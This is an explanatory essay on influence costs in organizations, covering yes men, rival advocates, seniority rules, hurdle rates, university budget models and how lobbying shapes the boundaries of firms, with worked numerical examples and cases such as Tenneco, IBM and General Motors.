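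A change to the focus-group example shows the harm done when motives are unclear. Suppose the seller thinks the supplier's disagreement is equally likely to be 2 or 6, and still gives the evidence half the weight. The supplier will put in 2.8 units of effort if the disagreement is 6 and 1.2 if it is 2. The seller can only subtract the average of 2 units, so the campaign ends up 0.4 points too close to the supplier's wishes in the first case and 0.4 points too far from them in the second. The effort now makes decisions worse as well as taking time, and part of the loss falls on people who exaggerate less than the decision-maker suspects.

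Milgrom and Roberts use the example of the US Congress, which has to rely on the armed services for information about what the services need. Congress knows that they have reasons to distort this information. But a request for a new weapon usually reflects some mixture of real danger, rivalry with another service and an officer's hopes of promotion, and Congress can't separate these. Even if it knew everyone's motives, it would still have to infer what the officers know, such as whether a general who wants more aircraft has seen alarming intelligence. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that inefficient decisions must be expected. They don't measure the inefficiency, which would be hard to do because the budget is so complicated.

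Distortion is easier to undo when a division can leave figures out but can't forge them. Headquarters can treat each missing figure as bad news, and the division will then produce every figure that isn't terrible. This works only if headquarters knows which figures exist. It knows to expect a standard sales report, but it may have no idea that an engineer ran an unofficial test last month.

The Nokia case probably belongs with the distortions that people fail to undo. McEntire explains it, along with the *Challenger* disaster and the fraudulent accounts at Wells Fargo, partly by Crawford and Sobel's model, in which strong disagreement makes reports meaningless. But in that model the receiver knows the reports are meaningless. Executives who understood that every manager would send good news regardless of the facts would learn nothing from it, and would have reason to look for information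 elsewhere. If Nokia's optimistic reports helped keep Symbian going, somebody at the top presumably believed at least some of them.

### Yes men

Subordinates may also adjust their reports to match what the boss already thinks. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows that the way the firm rewards them for finding things out can cause this, even if they don't care what the boss decides.

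Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* models a boss who wants an estimate of some number, such as the best value for a design parameter, and an employee who can estimate it more accurately by working harder. The boss has a rough estimate too. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can judge the employee's work only by comparing the two estimates. Rewarding the employee for an estimate close to the boss's encourages effort, because both estimates depend on the same truth and a careful one will usually be closer to the boss's than a careless one.

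Reports become distorted when the employee can find out what the boss thinks. Suppose the employee's work points to 60, but a remark in a meeting suggests that the boss favours 40. The employee is rewarded for agreeing closely with the boss, so does best to report a number between the two, perhaps 50. A boss who reads 50 can't tell whether the employee found 50, or found 60 and shaded it. The report partly repeats the boss's own opinion, but the boss may mistake it for independent support. Employees also have a reason to spend working time studying the boss instead of the design.

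Prendergast concludes that a firm may forgo incentive pay to keep its workers honest, although they will then have less reason to work hard. In the model, the desire to conform also makes centralized decisions more likely, because a firm gains less from involving subordinates if their reports largely copy the boss's view.

Overcoming Bias objects that a boss in this model should keep quiet until the employee has reported, but real bosses who surround themselves with yes men tend to announce their opinions. The blog suggests that these bosses have superiors who judge them in the same way, so a boss whose staff disagree looks incompetent. This is a guess, but it would explain why a boss might want agreement more than information.

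Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute the trade-off. They show that a firm with the best possible contract can get both full effort and truthful reports, so subjective evaluation doesn't have to produce yes men. How far this helps depends on whether firms can write and keep such contracts. Firms that promote people based on a manager's general impression don't seem to have done so.

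### When rival advocates improve decisions

The wish to influence a decision can also motivate people to look for evidence. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, argue that an organization can use this motive by assigning the two sides of a question to different people.

Suppose headquarters must decide whether to expand a product line, drop it or leave it alone. If it finds evidence both for expanding and for dropping the line, the two cancel out and it leaves the line alone, just as it would with no evidence. Suppose also that headquarters can't measure how hard anyone searches, so it can tie rewards only to its decision. A single investigator who earns a bonus when the decision changes something will stop after finding the case for expansion, because evidence for dropping the line would forfeit the bonus. One who earns a bonus when nothing changes needn't search at all. If there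 are two advocates, one who gains from expanding the line and one who gains from dropping it, both have a reason to search. Each may hide unwelcome evidence, but the other has a reason to find it.

*Partisan Advocates* finds that hiring partisan agents costs a decision maker less than hiring impartial ones, especially when the partisans argue opposite sides, even if contracts can reward the information itself. Presumably someone who cares about the result needs less pay to do the research. Inside a firm, the division heads who stand to gain or lose from a decision are already on the payroll.

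Powell acknowledges that the model leaves out a benefit of lobbying. People often have to be credible to be persuasive, so they gather useful information in order to influence a decision. Powell refers to a 2008 study by Laux along these lines. The benefit is most likely when investigating a problem overlaps with arguing about it, for instance because both require mastering something complicated. Even then, the result may depend on expectations. A decision maker who expects well-researched arguments gives them a lot of weight, which makes them worth preparing. If the decision maker expects little and gives arguments little weight, managers don't do the research.

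The argument for advocates works best when headquarters can check their evidence. When people can exaggerate but must use their own resources to do it, how headquarters consults them matters a great deal. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (Vaccari 2022) studies a choice between two options where the advisers know the facts and the decision maker doesn't. Bigger lies use up more resources. For example, a manager who has staff fabricate data has fewer staff for real work.

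Vaccari finds that some effort is always wasted when there is only one adviser. Suppose a division would have to spend everything it gains from a project's approval to overstate the profit by $3 million. It will never exaggerate by more than that, so headquarters can be certain that the project won't lose money only if the division claims a profit of at least $3 million. If headquarters insists on this, a division whose project will earn $1 million has to exaggerate by $2 million to get it approved. Approval is the right decision, but the division has spent resources on exaggerating the profit of a sound project.

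The incentives change if a rival division with the same gains and costs wants the project rejected and can reply to the first division's report. Headquarters believes a claim of profit unless the rival reports a loss of at least $3 million. If the project will earn $1 million, the rival would have to misstate the result by $4 million, which costs more than winning is worth. If it will lose $1 million, the rival would have to exaggerate by only $2 million, which is worth the cost. The first division can foresee this and has no reason to claim a profit, so it reports the loss, and the rival has nothing to contradict. Both divisions tell the truth without spending anything on persuasion, and headquarters needn't commit to anything in advance.

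Vaccari proves that hearing opposing advisers in public, one after the other, is the only simple arrangement that reliably produces this result. Headquarters could question advisers separately and compare their answers, but the advisers might agree on a story beforehand. Advisers who want the same thing can support each other's exaggerations even in public. *Competition in costly talk* (Vaccari, 2023) shows that if two opponents report at the same time, headquarters learns only part of what they know.

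The rules of the debate can also undo the benefit. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi consider two parties who gather evidence and choose what to show a court. They find that, without suitable safeguards, letting each side question the other to suggest that it is holding something back makes the court's decisions worse.

Vaccari's result also depends on both advisers knowing the facts, and on headquarters knowing roughly what each would gain and what each would lose by lying. Congress often knows neither of these things about the armed services. The services' interests are also opposed only on some questions. When the army and the navy compete for a fixed sum, each has good reason to expose the other's weak requests. But both are likely to want a larger total, so Congress can't count on either to argue for a smaller one.

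## Rules that limit lobbying and what they cost

Rival advocates won't always correct each other, so organizations also adopt rules that make lobbying less worthwhile. In Powell's model, people lobby harder when they care more about a decision, when they disagree more with whoever makes it, and when that person gives more weight to evidence they can influence. A rule can reduce lobbying by reducing any of these three factors. Many such rules are rigid practices, meaning they keep headquarters from responding to some information, including information that would improve the decision.

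### Seniority and compressed pay

Promotion by seniority removes the reason to build credentials or charm the boss, because neither brings the job sooner. In the earlier promotion example, giving the job automatically to whoever joined first would have kept both employees working instead of taking courses and left the firm $8,000 better off.

When candidates are equally able, a firm loses nothing by promoting the most senior. Otherwise, as Powell notes, it may promote someone who is less talented or doesn't suit the job. The rule also prevents the least wasted effort when one candidate is clearly better, because a few weeks of courses wouldn't change the outcome and neither candidate would have much reason to take them even without the rule. A firm could apply seniority only when the candidates are close in ability, but then a manager would have to decide what counts as close, and employees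 could lobby over that.

A firm can instead leave the choice to its managers and narrow the pay gap between the old job and the new one. In a Tullock contest, effort is proportional to the prize, so halving the raise halves the effort candidates put into winning it. But a smaller raise also gives less incentive to those who would have competed by doing better work. Milgrom and Roberts, in their chapter in Alt and Shepsle, also expect such policies to drive away valued employees who can earn more elsewhere.

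A division head whose bonus depends heavily on the division's profits will press for capital even when another division could use it better. A smaller bonus reduces this lobbying, but it also gives the division head less reason to make the division profitable.

In the 1980s, large Japanese firms seemed to combine several of these rules successfully. Milgrom and Roberts describe lifetime employment for key decision makers, promotion largely by seniority, small pay differences among people of the same age, and fairly low pay for senior executives. Investment and promotion decisions therefore changed little for the employees they concerned, so firms could consult them widely without inviting much lobbying. The American Prospect (1992) also reported that Japanese workers advanced by seniority until well into their careers. Tachibanaki and Maruyama call the effect of length of service on pay and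 promotion one of the most important features of Japanese industrial relations.

That description became less accurate after Japan's growth slowed in the 1990s, when many large companies tied more of their pay to performance and a growing share of workers held temporary or part-time jobs without these protections. Milgrom and Roberts also gave no measurements of how much employees in these firms lobbied, so the example illustrates their theory but doesn't test it.

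### Hurdle rates and restricted access

Many companies set a hurdle rate, the minimum expected return a project needs before headquarters will fund it. If money costs the company 8 percent a year and the hurdle is 15 percent, division heads have no reason to argue for a project that everyone expects to return 10 percent. Milgrom and Roberts mention another use for hurdle rates, from work by Holmström and Ricart. A company can offset managers' fear of risky projects by rewarding investment and growth for their own sake, and a high hurdle then presumably stops them from investing too much.

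The company loses some good projects because of the hurdle rate. A $10 million project that returned 12 percent would earn $400,000 a year more than its funding costs but fall below the hurdle. A division head who wants the project can forecast 16 percent instead, so the hurdle limits lobbying only as far as headquarters can check the forecast.

Restricting access to decision makers removes employees' chance to affect a decision without changing what they stand to gain or lose from it. Managers can hold fewer and shorter meetings, cut the staff who gather information, or keep employees from knowing who will evaluate them. Managers will be tempted to relax the restriction whenever somebody seems to have useful information, so Powell suggests ways to make that harder. Executives can work far from the people who want their attention, leave decisions to someone who follows rules strictly, or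 even decide too early, before the useful information arrives.

### When closing the door pays

Powell compares the time that a rule against lobbying saves with the information it keeps out. Suppose one manager controls two decisions and another manager would like both to go differently. Each manager puts a weight of 1 on each decision. Prior precision, which measures how much they know before any evidence arrives, is also 1. Each decision should depend half on the evidence and half on prior knowledge.

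The evidence is worth 1 in this case. It lowers the average squared error in each decision from 1 to 0.5. Each manager loses half the squared error on each decision, so the evidence reduces the expected loss by 0.25 for each of the two managers on each of the two decisions.

The cost of lobbying rises with disagreement. If disagreement is 1, the manager without control puts in 1 unit of effort, which costs half its square, or 0.5. Closing the channel would save 0.5 and lose 1, so allowing the lobbying is better. If disagreement is 2, the effort doubles and its cost rises to 2. Closing the channel would then save 2 and still lose only 1, so closing it is better. The saving and the loss are equal when disagreement is about 1.41.

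In Powell's appendix, the managers can also compromise by adding noise to the evidence, as if they had closed some lines of communication and left others open. The last column of the table applies those formulas to find the compromise with the smallest combined loss from the remaining lobbying and the lost information.

| Disagreement | Cost of lobbying if open | Information lost if closed | Cost of best compromise |
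|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 (fully open) |
| 1.41 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 4.50 | 1 | 0.94 |

At a disagreement of 2, the best compromise cuts the weight on the evidence from a half to an eighth. This loses three quarters of the evidence's value but reduces the cost of lobbying from 2 to about 0.13. By these formulas, some restriction is worthwhile when disagreement exceeds 1, and a complete ban is never the best choice.

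Improving the evidence can strengthen the case for excluding it. Suppose disagreement is 1.2 and the managers can only open or close the channel. With the original evidence, closing the channel would save 0.72 and lose 1, so keeping it open is better. If the evidence improved until it deserved three quarters of the weight, closing the channel would save 1.62 and lose 1.5, so closing it would be better.

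Higher stakes have a similar effect. If both managers care twice as much, the evidence is worth twice as much but the lobbying costs four times as much. If only the manager in charge cares more, the evidence becomes more valuable and the lobbying stays the same, which strengthens the case for an open door. This fits Milgrom's advice to save discretion for decisions that matter to the organization.

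The calculation leaves out the useful research that lobbying can prompt, which would be a reason to hear lobbyists, and distortions that the decision maker can't undo, which would be a reason not to.

### Budgets that each unit must earn

Some universities make each school a "tub on its own bottom", responsible for its own income and spending apart from formula-based payments to or from the centre. Milgrom and Roberts argue that this limits attempts to get hold of other people's money. When the centre pays for salaries and research, professors can try to get more by pointing to a better-treated department. With separate budgets they can still complain, but the centre can't easily move the other department's money to them. Companies sometimes spin off loss-making subsidiaries for a similar reason.

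American universities call a version of this rule responsibility center management. The University of Pennsylvania adopted it in 1974, and Indiana became the first public university to do so in 1990, according to Oregon State University's *Setting the Stage*. Kelchen's *Do Responsibility Center Management Budget Models Encourage Entrepreneurship* (2026) counts 58 adopters among 154 public research universities by the 2023–24 academic year, up from 13 in 2004–05. Under the traditional method, each unit's budget depends on what it received the year before, and a unit that wants more has to lobby the university's leaders through a special request.

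The newer model is supposed to turn this effort towards earning money. Master's programmes should show the change clearly, because one unit usually does most of the teaching and so keeps more of the tuition. But Kelchen found no evidence that adopters changed the number or types of their master's programmes or the total degrees they awarded. Earlier studies in Kelchen's review were more favourable. One found that tuition revenue rose at three of four adopters, and another found more master's graduates but fewer doctoral ones. These outcomes don't show whether deans now spend less time lobbying the centre.

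Separate budgets also make it harder to move money to where it would do more good. Kelchen lists concerns about competition between departments and neglect of subjects that bring in little revenue. Universities therefore usually keep some money at the centre for shared plans and for units that can't balance their budgets. This probably prevents some harm, but it gives deans something to lobby for again.

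The centre may also change its demands in a crisis. When federal funding cuts hurt Harvard's finances, the university asked its business school to contribute a larger surplus to the university's overall results. The target for fiscal 2026 rose over the summer from about $60 million to $82 million, and a later presentation projected $97 million for 2027 (Ethier, 2026, *Harvard Calls On Its B-School To Help Plug University’s Budget Gap*, drawing on reporting by *The Harvard Crimson*). The request may have been sensible, since the business school depends less on federal money than some of Harvard's other schools. But a school that expects such requests has less reason to build up a surplus and more reason to argue that it can't spare one.

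### Bureaucracy as a remedy

If rigid practices prevent more losses than they cause, a firm can be bureaucratic and doing badly without bureaucracy being the cause. Powell calls bureaucracy "the lesser of two evils", the other being heavy lobbying.

Suppose two firms face the costs calculated above. One has disagreement of 1 and an open door, while the other has disagreement of 2 and a closed door. Powell's formulas also include the remaining errors and what the second manager loses because the first one's preferences prevail, which brings total losses to 2.5 in the open firm and 6 in the closed one. Greater disagreement causes both the closed firm's higher losses and its closed door. Opening the door would raise its losses to 7, although a consultant who compared the two firms might recommend it.

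Powell uses this reasoning to reinterpret a survey that Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen published in 2007. They scored manufacturing firms from 1 to 5 on 18 practices, including how they decided promotions and whether they had programmes for continuous improvement. Firms with higher scores had higher sales and profits, grew faster and were less likely to go out of business. Powell suggests that some low-scoring firms may have chosen practices that suit a difficult situation. If so, an outsider who forced them to adopt the high-scoring practices would make them less efficient.

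*Does Management Matter* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2011), co-written by Milgrom's collaborator John Roberts, describes an experiment that bears on this prediction. The researchers offered free consulting to large Indian textile firms, and 17 firms with 28 plants took part. Control plants received a month of diagnosis. Randomly chosen treatment plants also received four months of help in adopting standard practices, such as maintaining machines regularly and recording why they broke down.

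Productivity rose by 11 percent and annual profits rose by about $230,000. The consulting would have cost the firms about $250,000 at commercial prices, so it would have paid for itself in little more than a year. The owners also introduced the practices at their other plants. In the later journal version, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues estimated a first-year productivity gain of 17 percent and found that the improvements led firms to open more plants within three years.

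The sample was small, and only 17 of the 66 firms the consultants contacted were willing to take part. Still, the result is strong evidence that these firms had not already chosen the best practices. Bloom and colleagues think lack of information was a major reason. Some owners had never heard of the practices, and many saw no need for quality control because their cloth was as good as other local firms'. Powell accepts that outside help can improve performance when managers are unaware of better practices or have made mistakes.

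Recording why a loom broke down may differ from seniority rules and closed-door policies, because it gives employees little to lobby over. The consultants' changes also helped owners monitor their plant managers, and the owners responded by giving those managers more say over hiring, investment and pay. In Powell's model, better evidence increases lobbying only if people can skew it. A count of defects in cloth is presumably harder to skew than the wording of a focus group question.

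Larger surveys are consistent with both explanations. In *Management as a Technology*, Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2015) collected data on more than 10,000 firms in 30 countries to ask whether some management practices work like a technology or are just alternative styles. They attribute about a fifth of the differences between countries to how strongly markets reward better-managed firms with more business. This fits the view that some firms have better methods than others, but Powell would also expect firms in easier circumstances to score better and win more business.

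Bloom, Genakos and colleagues find that firms tend to have better management practices where competition is stronger and workers are more skilled, and that performance-based promotion is more common where labour regulation is lighter. Some firms may therefore promote by seniority because they have little choice under the law, rather than because they are badly informed or want to prevent lobbying. To test Powell's argument directly, researchers would have to change a rule that limits lobbying. For example, they could replace seniority with managers' judgment at randomly chosen plants and measure performance and the time spent on lobbying.

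### Constitutional limits on government

Rulers who can seize property or change taxes at will also have a commitment problem, because merchants and lenders know that a ruler who promises restraint could change his mind. Milgrom and Roberts quote the economic historians Rosenberg and Birdzell, who think early trade in Western Europe benefited when courts became more predictable and regular taxes replaced arbitrary seizure. Constitutions can help by limiting what a government may do and who may do it.

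Milgrom and Roberts's main example is England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary and then limited the crown's powers over law and taxation. They cite work by North and Weingast for their claim that economic gains followed. On this view, the government benefited from losing some discretion, because people were more willing to lend to it once the king could no longer easily refuse to repay them.

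Economic historians still disagree about how much of England's later growth came from these changes. The example also illustrates the misuse of authority better than it illustrates influence costs. A king who couldn't seize property could do less damage on his own initiative, but much of the crown's discretion passed to Parliament, which people could lobby instead.

People also have reason to lobby over the rules that limit lobbying, since one rule may settle many later decisions. Suppose two departments compete every year for $10,000 in a Tullock contest, in which two equal rivals together spend half the prize. Over ten years they waste $50,000. If they instead compete once over a rule that decides who gets the money for all ten years, the prize is $100,000 and they still waste $50,000, ignoring interest. The rule therefore saves nothing when both departments know whom each version of it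 will favour.

The departments waste less if they are less certain who would get the money under each rule. Suppose each department thinks it has a 75 percent chance of getting the money under the rule it prefers and a 25 percent chance under the other rule. Getting its preferred rule is then worth only $50,000 to each department, and the two together spend $25,000 lobbying over the choice. If each has an even chance under either rule, neither has a reason to lobby over which one is chosen.

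Milgrom and Roberts recommend setting rules early and making them hard to change, for instance by requiring the consent of nearly everyone affected, because people who discover that a rule works against them will otherwise try to reopen it. But a rule that is hard to change will sometimes outlast its usefulness, and if nearly everyone has to agree, a few people can hold out for better terms.

Universities that change their budget rules have difficulty avoiding lobbying. In spring 2025, Temple University decided to abandon responsibility center management, which had become unsustainable under its financial pressures, according to the university's *One Temple*. It asked a task force to recommend a replacement. By then each college knew how many students it had and could estimate how much money a proposed formula would bring it. Some universities make such estimates even easier. Kelchen describes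 "shadow years" in which they calculate budgets under both the old and new models but still distribute money under the old one. Deans can then see what they would gain or lose while they still have time to lobby for changes.

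## Lobbying costs as a limit on the size of firms

A large company could buy many small ones, let each run as before, and intervene only where doing so would raise profits. It would then do at least as well as the small firms did separately, so it is puzzling that one giant firm hasn't absorbed the whole economy.

Williamson called this policy selective intervention. The economist Fred Taylor used a similar argument to defend socialism in 1929. He argued that a socialist state could allocate goods as well as a capitalist economy by giving citizens an income, letting them spend it as they chose, and producing what they bought.

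In their chapter in Alt and Shepsle, Milgrom and Roberts answer that headquarters can't have the authority to make good interventions without also having the authority to make bad ones. A bad intervention can still be very good for somebody, such as a division that gains another division's budget, so some people will work to bring it about and others to prevent it. Headquarters can discourage them by giving up some of its power to intervene, but it then loses some helpful interventions too.

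Selective intervention would require a decision maker who wants to step in only when it helps and can reject a proposal after considering it without changing how anyone behaves. An honest and capable executive may meet the first condition but not the second, because employees will still spend time preparing proposals. Milgrom and Roberts note that authority can be costly even when it is rarely used.

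### Tenneco and Houston Oil

Milgrom and Roberts consider it a good test when a conglomerate buys another company, because the buyer gains authority over the new division without merging the two companies' operations. Tenneco, then the largest conglomerate in the United States, bought Houston Oil and Minerals Corporation in late 1980 and decided to run it as an independent subsidiary. Within a year, Houston had lost 34 percent of its managers, 25 percent of its explorationists, who look for new oil and gas, and 19 percent of its production staff. Tenneco could no longer keep it as a separate unit.

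Pay seems to have been part of the trouble. Houston had given its key people large bonuses linked to production, while a Tenneco executive said that the company had to "apply the same standard of compensation to everyone." Milgrom and Roberts suggest two reasons Tenneco could have insisted on a uniform standard. Its executives may have seen a chance to cut generous pay and not believed Houston's warnings about the consequences. Or employees in other divisions may have wanted the same package, which made an exception for Houston hard to keep.

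Only the pressure from other divisions would be an influence cost. If the executives cut pay on their own initiative, they misused their authority.

The purchase also gave managers new things to lobby about. Milgrom and Roberts imagine an older division asking headquarters to make the new division buy supplies from it. Suppose the older division charges $100 for a part, to cover its overheads, and an outside supplier charges $80, so the new division prefers the outside supplier. If making one more part costs the older division only $60, the company as a whole would save $20 by buying internally. Headquarters therefore has good reason to listen, but the older division has good reason to understate the $60. The new division's managers must prepare their own case, and must also explain why their salaries should stay out of the general pool. If they ran an independent company, they would not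 have to make either case to Tenneco.

The departures show that a promise of independence didn't keep Houston's staff, but they don't show how much lobbying contributed to them. Milgrom and Roberts don't report how many people leave a comparable oil company in a normal year. Tenneco bought Houston during an oil boom, so experienced explorationists may have had attractive offers elsewhere. Tenneco may also have standardized pay because its executives thought this was fair, without anyone asking for it. Tenneco already had an oil business whose employees could compare their pay with Houston's, so the case isn't an entirely clean test.

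Tenneco later left the industry. In October 1988 it agreed to sell nearly all of its oil subsidiary for more than $7.3 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tenneco to Sell Oil Interests for $7.3 Billion*. That sale covered far more than the former Houston business and came eight years after the purchase, so it does little to explain why so many people left in the first year.

Airlines may face a similar problem. Powell cites a 2009 study by Silke Forbes and Mara Lederman, who argue that pay is the main obstacle to mergers between major American airlines and regional carriers. Regional staff earn less, and after a merger they would lobby for the major airline's wages. The acquired staff at Houston earned more than their new colleagues, but in both cases a merger puts the pay gap inside one company, where headquarters has the power to remove it.

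### Why failing divisions lobby hardest

Employees have the most to lose when their division is shrinking and headquarters may cut their jobs. Meyer, Milgrom and Roberts (1992) conclude in *Organizational Prospects, Influence Costs, and Ownership Changes* that the prospect of decline and layoffs creates extra influence costs in organizations with several units. These extra costs would be smaller or absent in an organization that focused on one business.

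In their model, as *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* describes it, managers of a weak division spend time and effort trying to convince headquarters not to shrink the division. They fail, and headquarters still invests the right amount, so the only loss is the time and effort. The paper, by Scharfstein and Stein, offers another reason to expect more lobbying from weak divisions: their managers give up less by neglecting their work.

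Suppose an extra hour of a manager's work adds $1,000 to profit in a strong division and $400 in a weak one, and each manager gets a personal benefit worth 5 percent of the division's profit. That hour is worth $50 to the strong division's manager and $20 to the weak division's manager. If either manager could instead spend the hour attracting other employers at industry conferences, and so bargain for another $30 from the chief executive, only the weak division's manager would gain by going.

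Scharfstein and Stein also describe managers who make themselves hard to replace, for example by keeping accounts that a successor couldn't follow. The chief executive has to offer these managers something to stay. Shareholders would prefer that the offer be cash, but a chief executive who is also an employee may lose less personally by offering a larger investment budget. Weak divisions then get too much capital and strong ones too little. Rent-seeking here distorts investment as well as wasting time, and the distortion is likely to be largest when the divisions differ greatly in strength and the chief executive has weak financial incentives.

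On either account, selling a failing unit can benefit its parent company even if the buyer runs it no better. Suppose owning a unit saves the parent $3 million a year through shared services, while lobbying by the unit costs $1 million in a normal year and $5 million when layoffs are likely. The parent then gains $2 million in a normal year from keeping the unit, but loses $2 million a year once the unit declines and layoffs become likely. After a sale, the unit's employees have little reason to lobby their former parent, because it no longer decides who keeps a job.

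Meyer and colleagues think this helps explain why companies tend to sell poorly performing units, and why the buyers are often firms already in a related business. A focused buyer would have less of this lobbying. But it may also know more about running the unit, which would be reason enough to offer the best price.

Companies may also sell units because they need money. *A q Theory of Internal Capital Markets* (Dai, Giroud and colleagues, 2024) models a company with two divisions that finds it expensive to raise money from outside. When cash runs low, the company may sell even a productive division and pay shareholders any proceeds it doesn't need to run the other. Dai and colleagues add lobbying to the model as subsidies from the stronger division to the weaker. A sale ends these subsidies, which makes selling less costly. The two motives can therefore reinforce each other, but a company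 that sells because of lobbying would sell a declining unit even when it had plenty of cash, while a company that needs money might sell a healthy one.

Influence costs don't prevent companies from combining several businesses. Dai and colleagues cite an estimate that firms with more than one division produce about three quarters of American manufacturing output. A theory of the firm's boundary therefore has to explain when the benefits of common control outweigh its drawbacks.

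### One manager in charge or two

Powell's model has two managers and two decisions. One manager makes both decisions if the two belong to the same firm, and each makes one if they run separate firms.

Suppose both managers put a weight of 1 on each decision, their disagreement is 1, and the evidence gets half the weight in each decision. By the effort formula given earlier, if one manager controls both decisions, the other puts in 1 unit of effort. If each manager controls one decision, each puts in half a unit to sway the other's decision, so total effort is still 1 unit.

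The cost of this effort differs, because each manager's cost is half the square of the effort that manager puts in. One unit from one manager costs 0.5, while half a unit from each of two managers costs 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25. Separate firms therefore do better when the weights are equal and lobbying has no limits.

Unified control can still be better if one manager cares more than the other. That manager would make both decisions, and the losses from an unwelcome decision would fall on the manager who minds them less. The table adds these losses to the cost of lobbying. It keeps the less concerned manager's weight at 1 and omits errors from imperfect evidence, which are the same under both arrangements.

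| Weight of the manager who cares more | Total loss if that manager controls both decisions | Total loss if each manager controls one |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.41 |
| 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.66 |

In this example, unified control wins once one manager cares about a third more than the other. In general, if *H* is the higher weight, *L* is the lower one and *p* is the weight on the evidence, separate firms do at least as well when

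*p*² ≥ (*H* − *L*) / (3*L*² − *H*²).

This condition applies when *H* is greater than *L* but less than about 1.73 times as large. Above that ratio, unified control is always better, because the manager who cares more would lobby so hard over a decision someone else controlled that dividing control wouldn't even reduce the cost of lobbying.

Separate firms thus do better when the managers have similar stakes and rely heavily on evidence that others can distort. The size of the disagreement does not affect this comparison, because both kinds of loss grow with its square. That result depends on the assumed cost of effort. If the cost of each additional unit of effort rose at an increasing rate, greater disagreement would favour separate firms.

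### Unified control and rigid rules

The comparison changes if managers can also close the channel through which lobbying works. Nobody lobbies when it is closed, so separate firms lose their advantage and a single manager should make both decisions. The next table covers the case where one manager has a weight of 1.2, with a prior precision of 1 as in the earlier closed-door example. It also adds the loss from ignoring the evidence.

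| Arrangement | Total loss when disagreement is 1 | Total loss when disagreement is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate firms, open channel | 1.41 | 5.62 |
| One firm, open channel | 1.50 | 6.00 |
| One firm, closed channel | 2.10 | 5.10 |

The managers should run separate firms when disagreement is 1, but merge and stop listening to each other's evidence when it is 2. Powell proves more generally that rigid rules make unified control more attractive, and that the best rules for a unified firm are at least as restrictive as those for separate firms. Bureaucracy in this model is a remedy for lobbying that makes some mergers worthwhile, whereas economists have often described it as the cost that limits the size of firms.

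Influence costs therefore don't always keep firms small. Heavy lobbying between two firms can be a reason to merge them, if the merged firm is willing to be rigid. But influence costs can still limit growth in other ways. Powell suggests that expanding a business may raise each manager's stake in what the others decide, and that entering new lines of business may bring in managers who want different things. To avoid the extra lobbying, a firm might pass up profitable opportunities.

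The model simplifies the firm by putting one of the two managers in charge, with no separate headquarters. Powell notes that giving both decisions to an unbiased but uninformed executive at headquarters might lead to good decisions, but also to a lot of lobbying.

Powell also uses the model to interpret research on which firms make their own inputs. Reviews of this research found good support for the prediction that firms integrate when they are locked into dealing with each other, but much less for the prediction that uncertainty has the same effect. In Powell's model, uncertainty encourages lobbying, which favours a merged firm with rigid rules, but it also makes those rules more harmful, because they exclude evidence that people need more when they are uncertain. Researchers usually can't measure the second effect, so they may underestimate the first. Powell offers this as a possible explanation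 and doesn't test it.

### IBM's personal computer division

A large company might try to avoid these problems by giving a new business almost complete independence. Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson (2012), in *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope*, use the histories of IBM and Microsoft to study why dominant companies often do badly when technology changes. Bresnahan and colleagues find this puzzling because such a company could apparently imitate its new competitors by creating a "firm within a firm."

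At both companies, the old and new businesses had to share important assets. Bresnahan and colleagues find that as the new businesses grew, this sharing imposed large costs on both sides and caused severe conflict. Each company eventually gave the old business control over the new one, which effectively crippled the new business.

This history helps explain why the head of IBM's personal computer division spent so much time at headquarters after 1984. In Powell's model, a manager who can no longer make a decision has more reason to influence whoever can. Trying to influence headquarters also took days away from running the division, which was a serious loss, especially in a market changing as fast as personal computers.

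IBM owned the division throughout, so the case concerns control within a firm, not the firm's legal boundary. It suggests that a promise of independence is hard to keep once a new business becomes important to the old one. But lobbying may have caused only a small part of the damage. Somebody had to settle disputes over the shared assets, and managers of the old business may have made poor decisions about personal computers without being lobbied. IBM's competitors could also build compatible machines from widely available parts, which would have threatened its lead however IBM was organized.

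### Other explanations for the boundary

Milgrom and Roberts say that boundaries between firms reduce the opportunities for influence but don't remove them. Powell points out that companies lobby their suppliers for convenient delivery slots, the best batches of goods or particular members of staff. A company has little need to do this if it can easily change suppliers, but may do a great deal of it if it depends on a single one. Selling a division that must go on trading with its former parent could therefore replace internal lobbying with lobbying between the two companies.

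Williamson argued in 1971 that fiat, an order from above, is often "a more efficient way to settle minor conflicts" than haggling between firms. By Powell's figures, this is wrong if the boss remains open to persuasion, because lobbying costs are then twice as high in one firm as in two. Orders keep lobbying costs low when the boss decides without listening. For minor conflicts, this is close to Milgrom's advice about limiting discretion.

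Ellingsen and Miettinen (2025), in *Markets, Contracts, and Hierarchies*, model disagreement both within firms and between them. A buyer and potential suppliers sometimes fail to agree even when agreement would benefit both sides. If the buyer and supplier are separate firms, they may fail to agree on a project that suits the buyer. If the buyer owns the supplier's plant, it can insist on that project, but the two may fail to agree when the supplier's preferred project is the better one. When suppliers can enter the market cheaply, competition between them removes the problem and no merger is needed. When only one supplier enters, the buyer should own the plant if the buyer's preferred project is likely to be more profitable.

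Ellingsen and Miettinen apply this to General Motors and Fisher Body. Before 1919, General Motors bought bodies from several suppliers, at a time when makers of horse-drawn carriage bodies still had plenty of capacity. As demand for closed cars grew, it signed a ten-year contract with Fisher, which remained free to choose where to build its plants. Each new plant then required a negotiation, and General Motors usually got the nearby site it wanted. In 1926, after a tense dispute over whether to put a very large plant in Flint or Detroit, General Motors took over Fisher. By then the best site for a new plant was so likely to be next to a General Motors factory that there was little reason to leave Fisher with a veto.

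Here the drawback of a merger is that people inside the firm fail to agree, not that they spend time lobbying. Ellingsen and Miettinen say that economists have done little research on bargaining within firms, apart from the related work on influence costs.

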